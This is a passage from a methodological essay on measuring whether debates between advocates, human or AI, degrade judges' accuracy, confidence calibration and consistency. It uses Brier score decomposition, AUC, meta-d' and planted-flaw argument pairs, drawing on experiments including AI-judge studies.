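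The losses look much smaller in points on the website's scale. The gap between the average ratings of good and mediocre films fell from 35.4 points with counts alone to 34.3 with the excerpts in the first version, from 33.2 to 32.8 in the second, and from 35.1 to 30.5 in the third.

The effects look larger in standard deviations partly because of how Koehler scored each person. He divided the difference between their ratings of good and mediocre films by the spread of all their ratings. This corrects for people using the scale differently, but it can also hide a drop in that difference. Someone who rates good films about 90 and mediocre ones about 50 gets the same score as someone who rates them about 72 and 68, if the second person's ratings are proportionally less spread out. Reporting the raw difference as well avoids this problem.

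Two of the versions included a third group, which read two typical reviews instead of two extreme ones. Its scores fell between those of the other groups and didn't differ significantly from either. Some of the loss may therefore come from reading any excerpts, an effect that a neutral-text control is meant to detect.

The analysis also excluded people whose ratings barely separated good films from mediocre ones, on the grounds that they weren't paying attention. This rule and an attention check together removed about 6% to 8% of participants in each version. But a person badly confused by the conflicting excerpts would look the same as one who wasn't paying attention. A study of degradation should never exclude judges based on the score it is meant to measure.

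A second experiment asked 402 people about economic policies such as a carbon tax. On issues where the experts largely agreed, people who saw two economists disagree were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy, even though they had also seen the percentage of experts on each side.

Information about the balance of opinion can still help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the expert consensus.

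### When advocates can give reasons

Opposing advocates can also help people reach better decisions, and the reasons they give seem to matter more than the answers they recommend. In *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), 324 students took part in an experiment using two-choice SAT maths problems. For each problem, two participants saw the correct answer and advised the rest. One adviser earned money whenever a listener answered correctly, and the other whenever a listener answered incorrectly. The listeners knew this but didn't know which adviser was which.

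When the advisers could only name an answer, listeners were 14 percentage points more likely to be right than people who worked alone, with a 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 28. When the advisers could exchange reasons over three turns, the gain was 44 points, or 43 if they had to pay to speak. In these exchanges one adviser always told the truth and the other always lied, so their recommendations cancelled out. The improvement probably came from the reasons, although reading them may also have given listeners more time to think about the problem.

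The gain of 44 points probably overstates how much better the listeners reasoned, because the accuracy score counted a blank as a wrong answer. Listeners earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. If everyone had answered every problem, 44 more right answers per hundred would have been worth an extra 44 cents per problem. Listeners who saw the reasons earned only 13 to 15 cents more than people who worked alone. The two estimates come from different statistical models and needn't match exactly, but a difference this large suggests that many listeners answered problems they would otherwise have left blank and got some of them wrong.

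The benefit may also depend on the judge's skill. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing testimony alone didn't bring less sophisticated participants up to the level of more sophisticated ones. An average could hide a fall in $R$ among weaker judges if stronger judges improved.

Advisers in the 2008 experiment could choose their reasons from a short list of correct and incorrect ones or write their own. If the experimenters had assigned the reasons at random, they could have measured directly how much more a correct reason moved listeners than an incorrect one.

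### Who decides which argument is strong

Persuasion researchers usually choose their strong and weak messages by testing them on a separate group of people first. A message counts as strong if people who consider it carefully have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they mostly think of objections. This works for studying how people process messages, but it is risky in a test of judgement because, if "strong" only means that a message persuaded the first group, a high $R$ may only mean that the judge is persuaded by the same things.

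Presentation can change how people see an expert even when the evidence stays the same. *The Message or the Messenger* compared two versions of an expert's testimony that reported essentially the same data collection, analysis and conclusions, but one was written to give a more satisfying explanation. Mock jurors who got that version thought the expert had more expertise, and those who thought so were more likely to reach the verdict the testimony supported. If an experimenter labelled the more satisfying version "strong", judges who were swayed by presentation would score well, and their scores would fall if a debate taught them to ignore it.

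How well persuasiveness tracks the truth also depends on whether the judge hears one advocate or two opposing ones. Khan and colleagues made their AI advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model expected the judge to like best. This made AI judges more accurate when two advocates argued against each other, but less accurate when there was only one. The AI judges also favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse.

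It is safer to define strength by a flaw that people can identify without knowing which answer is right. Reviewers with opposing views on the moral question should independently choose the better version in each pair, without being told which one has the planted flaw. If nearly all choose the sound version, including those who reject its conclusion, the pair is usable. If reviewers choose according to their own side, the pair is measuring their moral views.

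Even a good set of pairs covers only part of moral reasoning. A judge may notice every missing comparison and still give too little weight to a donor's freedom or a patient's life. $R$ also has no correct size. Someone who opposes payment on principle has good reason to ignore evidence about waiting lists, and a judge who has learned a great deal from a debate may have good reason to give less weight to any one argument. The useful test therefore compares $R$ between similar groups of judges, some of whom saw a plain debate and others a manipulated debate with the same arguments.

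### Building pairs that differ by one flaw

The two versions of an argument should be the same except for the flaw. These examples continue the debate about paying kidney donors.

| Planted flaw | Sound version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| No difference from the comparison group | The waiting list fell by 30% where hospitals paid donors and stayed the same where they didn't | The waiting list fell by 30% where hospitals paid donors and by 30% where they didn't |
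| Wrong people asked | In a survey of paid donors, most said they had felt free to refuse | In a survey of hospital managers, most said paid donors had felt free to refuse |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | All the paid donors received counselling, so the youngest ones did too | Some of the paid donors received counselling, so the youngest ones did too |

The pairs have nearly the same length, tone and vocabulary, so a preference for long or confident arguments can't produce much of a gap. Both advocates need their own pairs, because if only the side in favour of payment made mistakes, a judge who noticed them would seem to lean against payment.

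Each human judge should see only one version, because seeing both would reveal what had changed. An AI judge can rule on both in separate contexts, which allows a direct comparison on every pair. The experimenter should include some pairs that differ only in harmless wording, such as "fell by 30%" and "dropped by 30%". If these changes move verdicts as much as the planted flaws do, the judge is reacting to wording.

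The opponent's speech has to stay the same in both versions, as it did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. If the opponent points out the flaw only when it is there, a judge could score well by trusting the rebuttal without examining the argument. These debates test whether judges find flaws by themselves. To test whether judges recognise a correct objection, the experimenter can also run a second set in which opponents respond freely, and score it separately.

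Manipulation must also leave the planted sentence unchanged. An advocate who adds jargon or a misleading anecdote should still state the waiting-list figures word for word. Otherwise $R$ could fall because the manipulation obscured or changed the flaw, rather than because judges became worse at weighing it.

### What judges give as their reasons

A judge can notice a difference in quality without acting on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people rated testimony based on research evidence as stronger and more credible than two kinds based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts didn't consistently differ in proportion to those ratings. The experimenter should therefore collect both verdicts and ratings of the arguments. If $R$ falls for verdicts but not for ratings, judges can still recognise quality but have stopped using it to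 reach their verdicts. As with control questions, the experimenter should ask for the verdict first.

Participants also rated one kind of intuition-based testimony as stronger than the other, although the researchers had put both in the same category. Experimenters can miss differences that matter to judges, which is another reason to test the pairs on independent reviewers.

Judges' explanations can show what went wrong in individual cases. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reviewed all 161 wrong verdicts out of the 953 that human judges gave in their main test. They read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, then tagged each verdict with one or more causes. These were the most common tags for debates, plus the tag for faulty logic.

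| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
|---|---|
| The advocate for the correct answer chose poor quotes | 67% |
| That advocate didn't respond adequately to the opponent | 26% |
| Quotes couldn't easily show that the answer was correct | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The judge made an invalid leap of logic | 2% |

These tags suggest that the advocates caused more of the errors than the judges did. But the researchers tagged only wrong verdicts, so poor quotes may have been just as common in debates that judges got right. The researchers also knew the correct answer, which made it easier to see what an advocate should have quoted. And the advocates were GPT-4-Turbo models, which are far weaker than 2026 models, so the percentages may not apply to current debates.

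A new experiment can avoid some of these problems by tagging the explanations for a random sample of right and wrong verdicts from every condition. The taggers shouldn't know whether the debate was manipulated, and two of them should tag each explanation independently so the experimenter can report how often they agree.

Planted flaws make the tagging easier, because it only requires checking whether the judge mentioned the flaw. If 60% of judges who heard the flawed waiting-list argument mention the neighbouring region after a plain debate, and only 30% do after a manipulated one, that is evidence that $R$ fell. It is weaker evidence than the verdicts, since people and AI models can both give reasons that didn't influence their decision. If verdicts are the same with and without the flaw, it probably had little influence on them, even if many of the explanations mention it.

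## Checking whether confidence still tracks correctness

A verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge was nearly certain or close to guessing. If judges also state probabilities, the experimenter can check their calibration and resolution. Calibration is good if the claims a judge rates at 80% turn out to be true 80% of the time. Resolution is high if claims with high ratings turn out to be true much more often than claims with low ones. A debate can eliminate resolution while leaving calibration perfect, so a study that reports only calibration can miss serious harm.

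### Asking judges for probabilities

The clearest question to ask a judge is "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that A is correct?" General confidence ratings are harder to score. For example, Carro and colleagues used a scale on which 0 meant "not at all confident", so a judge who was guessing could reasonably have answered either 0 or 50.

A bonus can give people a reason to answer honestly. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are immature cells that can indicate cancer. In the last phase, each person's chance of winning $4 was 1 minus their average squared error. If someone believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, their expected squared error is

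$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The researchers explained this without the formula, by telling people that greater certainty would help if they were right and hurt sharply if they were wrong. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such rules don't make people better calibrated, so the bonus encourages honesty but doesn't teach the skill. It should be the same before and after the debate, or the money could explain a change.

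An experimenter can measure an AI judge's confidence by asking it for a number or by reading the probability it assigns to the answers "A" and "B". Stated numbers are mostly too high, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), more than 78% of answers on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers, and this clustering could hide a small loss of confidence. The model's probabilities are finer, but they partly reflect how natural the wording is to the model. They may also be close to 100% for whichever answer the model has just argued for in its written reasoning. Neither method is clearly better, so the experimenter should choose one in advance and use it in every condition.

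### The Brier score and the 50% trap

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the judge gave to claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A judge who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores .25.

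To split the score, the experimenter groups the answers by stated probability. Suppose $n_k$ claims received the probability $p_k$, a share $o_k$ of them are true, and a share $o$ of all the claims are true. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

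Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that are true, and is .25 when half are true. Forecasters call the calibration error "reliability", although a lower value is better.

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 80% to half the claims and 20% to the rest, and those percentages of each group are in fact true. The calibration error is 0, the resolution is $(0.8-0.5)^2 = .09$, and the Brier score is .16. After a debate, the judge assigns 50% to every claim. Half the claims are true, so calibration is still perfect, but the judge's answers no longer distinguish true claims from false ones. The table compares these answers with two other outcomes.

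| Judge | Probabilities given | Share of those claims that are true | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 0 | .09 | .16 |
| Retreats to 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | .25 |
| Becomes overconfident | 95% / 5% | 80% / 20% | .02 | .09 | .18 |
| Degrades without noticing | 80% / 20% | 60% / 40% | .04 | .01 | .28 |

Two opposing persuaders could easily cause the judge's confidence to retreat to 50%, since each gives the judge reasons to doubt the other's answer. Good calibration alone therefore can't show that the persuaders did no harm. A calibration score would even rank the judge who retreated above the overconfident one, although the overconfident judge still separates true claims from false ones as well as before.

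This loss worsens the Brier score, but other losses may not. A judge who is always certain and right 70% of the time has a Brier score of .30. If that judge instead assigns 50% to everything, the score improves to .25 solely because the overconfidence is gone, even though resolution falls from .04 to 0.

In the blood-cell experiment, people judged 100 cells with feedback, practised on 100 more while seeing an AI's predictions, and then judged new cells alone. The AI was about 94% accurate. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only its answers. Calibration error fell only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, from .063 to .041. Resolution in that group rose by .010, which wasn't clearly more than in the others. People in that group seem to have moved their answers towards 50% in general, without learning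 which cells they should be less sure about. A debate could likewise improve calibration just by making judges more cautious.

Grouping the answers can also mislead. A judge who says 51% where they used to say 80%, and 49% where they used to say 20%, keeps a resolution of .09 and has a calibration error of .084. If the experimenter puts every answer from 40% to 60% in one group, both numbers become 0. The Brier score calculated from the original answers is .244 either way, so the experimenter should always report it alongside the split.

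Small samples produce some resolution by chance. If half the claims are true and a judge's answers carry no information, 20 answers spread over five groups have an average resolution of .05, and 100 answers have an average of .01. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives estimates that correct for this bias and formulas for their uncertainty, but the correction makes the estimates more variable.

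Comparing total Brier scores takes fewer answers. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the judge's full move to 50%, an experimenter needs about 56 independent answers per condition. If the judge moved only to 70% and 30%, and those rates were accurate, the experimenter would need about 290 per condition.

### When a retreat to 50% is reasonable

A judge may have good reason to lower a claim from 80% to 50%, for example if the debate reveals that a witness who seemed certain wasn't there. But if the judge's 80% ratings were accurate and the judge handles new evidence well, increases on other claims should balance these drops. A well-calibrated judge who moves every claim to 50% has lost information. Suppose that 40 of 100 claims rated at 80% move to 50% and the other 60 move to 100%, which keeps the average at 80%. If, of another 100 claims rated at 20%, 40 move to 50% and 60 move to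 0%, resolution across all 200 claims rises from .09 to .15.

A general retreat from confident ratings makes more sense if the earlier confidence was unjustified. If only half the claims rated at 80% were true, and half of those rated at 20%, the ratings did not separate true claims from false ones. The judge therefore had no resolution to lose and is right to move both ratings toward 50%. A retreat can also make sense if the judge learns that the experimenter picked questions on which first impressions are usually wrong.

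To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can use control questions to check how accurate the judge's ratings were before the debate. Asking every judge for a verdict, including those who answer 50%, also helps. A judge who says 50% but still picks the right answer 80% of the time has lost confidence but not the ability to choose, so d' would be unchanged. If verdicts also fall to chance, the judge can no longer tell which answer is right but does recognise the problem. This judge is less dangerous than the one in the last row of the table, because anyone relying on the verdicts can see they need another opinion.

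Moral questions without agreed answers have no outcome $y_i$ to put into the formula, so the Brier score can't show whether a drop in confidence was justified. Someone who was sure that paying kidney donors is wrong may have good reason to become unsure after hearing a strong case for paying them. The experimenter can instead check whether the judge loses just as much confidence when the opposing case contains a planted flaw.

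### Debates about COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues measured Brier scores before and after real debates. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. Each person judged whether a claim was true, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and judged the claim again after three rounds of either debate or consultancy. The consultant's side was picked at random. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

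| | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | .272 | .231 |
| Consultancy | .266 | .335 |

The paper describes these as changes in calibration, but the Brier score also depends on resolution. Readers can't separate the two using the published results, which give judges' accuracy at each confidence level but not the number of answers at each level.

The total scores set limits on resolution and calibration error. The researchers balanced true and false claims, so base-rate uncertainty was about .25. The score of .231 after debate therefore requires a resolution of at least .019, so the judges did not generally retreat to 50%. After consultancy, the calibration error must have been at least .085, and those judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

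We can't tell from the totals whether debate raised or lowered resolution. Resolution could have stayed at .04 while the calibration error fell from .062 to .021, or it could have fallen from .06 to .04 while the calibration error fell from .082 to .021. Both cases give exactly the published Brier scores, but in the second, debate would have made judges worse at separating true claims from false ones.

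Another weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. The researchers chose 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their starting scores were no better than those in consultancy, but they may have been better at learning from arguments. Some of the improvement from .272 to .231 could also come from answering twice, since there was no control in which judges simply answered again.

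### Whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

The probabilities so far have been about the claims. An experimenter can also score judges' confidence in their own verdicts, to test whether they are more confident when they are right. The total Brier score is the same either way, but its components differ. The judge who says 80% or 20% is always 80% confident in the answer they favour, so this confidence doesn't help to tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Resolution is .09 if the experimenter scores the claims and 0 if they score the verdicts. A paper that reports resolution needs to specify which of the two was scored.

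The area under the curve, or AUC, measures this second kind of separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives three right verdicts with 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones with 70% and 50%. The right verdict has higher confidence in five of the six pairings of a right verdict with a wrong one, so the AUC is 5/6, or .83. A value of .5 means confidence is no better than chance at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones.

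AUC ignores calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident when right and 99% confident when wrong. Their AUC is a perfect 1, although they are severely overconfident about their mistakes. AUC also can't distinguish a judge who is always 80% confident from one who is always 50% confident, because it is .5 for both. It has to be used alongside accuracy or d'.

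An average can hide a loss in one subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 AI models on 1,500 questions. One model's confidence had an AUC of .712 overall, but .889 on applied subjects and .485 on natural science, where it was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If advocates damage judgement only on the subject they argued about, the experimenter needs a separate AUC for that subject.

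AUC tends to rise when questions get easier, even if the judge is no better at knowing when they are right. Meta-d' helps correct for this. It is the d' a judge would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence if their confidence made full use of the evidence behind their verdicts. Dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio. Suppose a judge starts with d' and meta-d' both at 2. If a debate lowers both to 1, the M-ratio stays at 1, and the judge chooses less well but still has a sensible idea of which verdicts to trust. If only meta-d' falls to 1, the M-ratio is 0.5, and the judge chooses as well as before but is worse at recognising mistakes.

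Meta-d' works only when the judge chooses between two answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli explains that applying it to open-ended questions forces the M-ratio close to 1, however good or bad the confidence ratings are. Meta-d' therefore suits debates where the judge must pick A or B, but not those where the judge can also answer "neither".

### When AUC rises and accuracy falls

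Confidence can become more informative while answers get worse. In the temperature experiment, Cacioli measured the three models' confidence as the average log-probability of the words in their answers. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, which makes word choice more random, increased AUC by .071 to .146 in all six combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B-Base on trivia questions, AUC rose from .751 to .857 while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

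The model hadn't learned anything. Higher temperatures spread out the probabilities, and a wrong answer made of unlikely words is easy to recognise by its low probability. Response bias (c) also rose, from −2.51 to −1.43 on the same questions, so the model had become less ready to treat an answer as correct. The other two models moved the same way, but less. In a debate experiment, a higher AUC could similarly mean that judges had started making obvious mistakes as well as subtle ones.

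Some of the change may have come from how the software marked the answers. It looked for close matches to a list of accepted answers, and a human check found that it missed 30.1% of the correct ones. The paper argued that this wouldn't affect comparisons. But in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli found that the software often missed correct answers inside longer sentences, and that this penalised some models much more than others. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

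With better marking and a different measure of how informative confidence is about correctness, three of four models showed little change between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, although accuracy still fell. Only Llama-3-8B-Base's confidence was clearly more informative at higher temperatures, so the original result is most secure for that model. A-or-B verdicts avoid this marking problem because software can score them exactly.

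### How many answers these measures need

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six large human datasets. When scores were computed from 50 answers per person, scores from odd- and even-numbered questions had an average correlation of only .42. With 100 answers it was .86, so Rahnev recommends at least 100 per person for studying differences between people. Scores from different days agreed much less. The M-ratio's reliability across days was .23 with 100 answers and .42 with 400.

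*Measuring metacognitive performance* recommends collecting at least 400 answers, using questions that people get right about 80% of the time. At 60% accuracy, simulations needed around 1,000 answers for the M-ratio to reach a reliability of .6. This is a serious problem for studying degradation, because the measure is noisiest for the judges who have got worse.

Few human judges could give that many verdicts on debates. At 11 minutes each, as in the COVID-19 experiment, 100 verdicts would take more than 18 hours. A judge could more practically answer 100 short control questions, although these test the judge's confidence outside the debate. An AI judge can rule on 400 different debates, but repeated verdicts on a few questions wouldn't provide the same information.

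Low reliability matters less when comparing conditions than when ranking individual judges. Even with only a few verdicts from each judge, the experimenter can fit one regression to everyone's answers. It predicts whether a verdict is right from the judge's confidence, the condition and the interaction between the two, and it allows each judge a different average accuracy. If confidence predicts correctness less well after manipulated debates than after plain ones, the interaction term will show it. The experimenter should also compare how widely judges spread their ratings in each condition, because a judge who shrinks all their answers towards 50% will have a steeper slope without knowing any more.

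## Comparing a judge's answers before and after deliberation

Unlike Brier scores and d', consistency doesn't need an answer key, which makes it attractive for moral questions. But people use the word for three different things, and an unchanged answer after deliberation is not by itself evidence of how well the judge reasons.

| Kind of consistency | Example | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|
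| Repeat agreement | The judge opposes paying kidney donors, and gives the same answer when asked again | Noisier verdicts |
| Coherence | The judge prefers a tax credit to cash and cash to no payment, and also prefers a tax credit to no payment | Noise, or standards that shift between comparisons |
| Unchanged answer | The judge opposes payment both before and after the debate | Nothing by itself, since a good argument should change minds |

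An experimenter who counted every changed answer as damage would give the best score to a judge who ignored the debate.

### The same answer when asked again

Suppose a judge gives their usual answer to a question with probability $p$ and the other answer the rest of the time. If two attempts are independent, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 82% when $p$ is .9 and 58% when it is .7. In the model of cancelling advocates, where noise lowers accuracy from 84% to 72%, repeat agreement would fall from 73% to 60%. The experimenter could detect that fall without knowing which verdicts were right.

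It would take more data, though. An 80% chance of detecting the fall requires about 190 pairs of verdicts (380 verdicts) in each condition, compared with about 180 verdicts when there is an answer key.

The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every question. If a judge always gives the same answer to half the questions and guesses on the rest, $p$ averages .75 and the formula predicts 62.5% agreement, but the actual agreement is 75%. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* explains that people choose more consistently when they strongly prefer one option, so they reverse their answers more often on close questions. This is another reason to use the same questions in every condition.

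The two attempts also have to be independent, so the second should use a new debate on the same question. People may remember their first answer, and an AI judge at a temperature of zero will nearly always respond to the same text in the same way. Even without these problems, rereading the same debate can hide the damage, because a misleading anecdote that fooled the judge the first time will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where the transcript determines all the noise, the judge in the model would always agree with itself but be right only 72% of the time.

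High repeat agreement doesn't mean high accuracy. A judge who gives the wrong answer 90% of the time has the same repeat agreement as one who gives the right answer 90% of the time. A judge who always picks the first speaker has 100% repeat agreement unless the experimenter swaps the speaking order.

### Noise that looks like a change of preference

Experiments on distraction and time pressure suggest that people's choices can become noisier while their preferences stay much the same. In *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018) report three experiments in which people did a demanding memory task while making risky choices, choosing between earlier and later rewards, or playing strategic games. In all three, the memory task mainly made choices less consistent and had less effect on what people preferred.

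An average can hide this difference. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, give the example of people who pick the riskier of two gambles 40% of the time, and 45% when rushed. Rushing may make them less averse to risk, or it may make them choose more randomly, which moves any percentage towards 50%.

Their model separates the two explanations. A gamble's utility is its average payout plus $\beta$ times the spread of its payouts, where $\beta$ is negative for someone who dislikes risk. The chance of choosing gamble $y$ over gamble $x$ is

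$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{U(y)-U(x)}{\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ measures inconsistency. If the riskier gamble is worse by 0.25 and $\theta$ is 1, a person picks it 40% of the time. Doubling $\theta$ raises that to 45%, and so does a milder dislike of risk that halves the gap to 0.125.

A second pair of gambles can show which change occurred. Suppose the riskier gamble is now better by 1, so the person picks it 84% of the time. Doubling $\theta$ lowers this to 69%, while adding 0.125 to the riskier gamble's relative utility raises it to 87%. In a debate experiment, researchers can do the same by including some questions on which judges initially favour A and others on which they favour B. Noise moves both sets of verdicts towards 50%, whereas a lean moves both towards the same side.

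In the first of Olschewski and Rieskamp's two experiments, 43 current and former students chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles under two time limits, 30 seconds and two seconds per choice. Across both experiments, people took more risks when rushed. In their model, this was due to less consistent choices, with no systematic change in risk preferences. Slightly more people also switched to simple rules that ignore some of the information.

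*Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* reports a similar result for tired people. Their attitudes to risk didn't change on average, but they became less stable from one test to the next. The researchers found the loss of stability in an analysis they hadn't planned, so it needs replication. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about differences between people. None of this work involved advocates, so it can't show that debate has the same effect.

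### Answers that fit together

Suppose a judge compares three policies in pairs, and each time follows an underlying ranking with probability $p$. The chance that the three verdicts form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, is

$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2p = p(1-p).$$

The chance of a circle is 9% when $p$ is .9, 21% when it is .7, and only 25% for a judge who guesses. The same judge would contradict a repeated verdict twice as often, so circles are an inefficient way to detect noise. But they can reveal shifting standards, which repetition misses. For example, a judge might compare cash with a tax credit on cost, but compare a tax credit with no payment on fairness. That judge could repeat every verdict and still produce a circle.

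*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test AI judges without human labels. Each judge compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing all 15 possible pairs in both orders. The first score is the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. The second is the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

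Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 main models. Reordering the answers changed its verdict on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of different ability, and on 25% when all six answers came from the same model. Newer models may do better.

Across the 13 models, error rates on 599 questions with known preferences correlated closely with both scores, with rank correlations of .89 for the first and .88 for the second. But more capable models tend to be more accurate and more consistent, so this doesn't show that the scores would detect a single judge getting worse after a debate.

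The second score also reflects circles less than its definition suggests, because every pair that flips with the order requires at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, flips account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08 changes needed per question. An experimenter who wants to measure circles should count them separately, using only pairs that don't flip.

A judge can also get a perfect result on both scores by calling every pair a tie. The scores could therefore improve after a debate that left the judge unable to choose between any of the options, so the experimenter should either forbid ties or report how common they are.

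Feng and colleagues also tested a form of debate in which several copies of one model, with roles such as critic and scientist, discussed each pair before reaching a verdict.

| Model and question set | Pairs that flipped, no debate | Pairs that flipped, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easier | 12.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, harder | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, easier | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, harder | 64.9% | 51.8% |

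Debate made verdicts less consistent in three of the four comparisons. The one improvement is doubtful, because in the paper's main results the same model's flip rate on the harder set without debate is 41.3%, which is lower than its rate with debate. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the way the copies took turns didn't remove the harm. By contrast, panels of different models that voted without discussion were slightly more consistent than their best member.

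These copies were judges talking to each other, so the result may not apply to a judge who listens to two assigned advocates. But it shows that discussion can make verdicts depend more on irrelevant details. Shifting standards may partly explain why AI judges are inconsistent in general. When Feng and colleagues had a model write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair, flips fell by 16%.

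### Order effects in moral judgment

The order in which people see cases also affects their moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected others.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports their follow-up experiment, which was designed to eliminate the effect. In it, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics judged versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a track where it kills one person. In another, someone saves the five by pushing one person in front of the boxcar. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

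People rated flipping the switch at 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Switching and pushing got the same rating from 24% of people when switching came first and from 45% when pushing came first. Philosophers showed about the same order effects as the other academics, as did those who claimed expertise on these cases or said they already had a stable opinion.

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effects were no smaller. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

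Judges can therefore give matching answers without having a coherent view. People who saw the pushing case first gave the two cases matching ratings more often, apparently because they adjusted their view of the switch case to fit the rating they had just given. Judges with a settled view of both cases would give matching ratings equally often in either order.

The effect of order on support for general principles is less clear. In the 2012 study, order changed philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect by 16 points. The doctrine treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. The effect did not replicate in the 2015 study, where support was 59% in one order and 62% in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also allow that some order effects may be rational, for example if the first case draws attention to something relevant in the second.

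Careful experts show order effects, so finding one after a debate isn't evidence that the debate damaged a judge's reasoning. To look for damage, an experimenter can give judges two related cases in random order and test whether the order effect is larger after a manipulated debate than after a plain one. This requires a large sample. If the effect on the switch case grew from 1 point to 1.5, the experiment would need about 325 people in each of four groups, one for each combination of order and type of debate, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

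### When agreement hides errors

A judge or a panel of judges can also become more consistent in a harmful way. In Shu's experiment with seven AI judges (August 2026), each model voted on a program, saw the other six verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning behind them, and voted again.

On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous votes from 39.5% to 95.2%. The majority's accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. By the third round, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 votes were unanimous.

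Arguments seem to have caused little of this convergence. In the first round, 96% of the models that changed their verdict moved towards the majority they had seen. When Shu replaced the real verdicts with random ones, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. The second-look control, which involved no peers, produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, and showing the real verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of it. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by only 4.3 more percentage points.

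The loss of dissent matters because people can use a close vote as a sign that a verdict needs checking. In the first vote on all 600 programs, the majority was right 65% of the time when the models split 4–3, compared with 85.5% otherwise. Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. This could correct the majority's verdict on two programs before the discussion, but it never changed the outcome afterwards.

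The 291 programs are weaker evidence for this harm than the count of unanimous errors suggests. The models initially disagreed about 176 of them, so checking every split vote would have meant checking 60% of the programs to find two-thirds of the errors. The majority was wrong on 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones, so an error was only slightly more likely when the vote was split.

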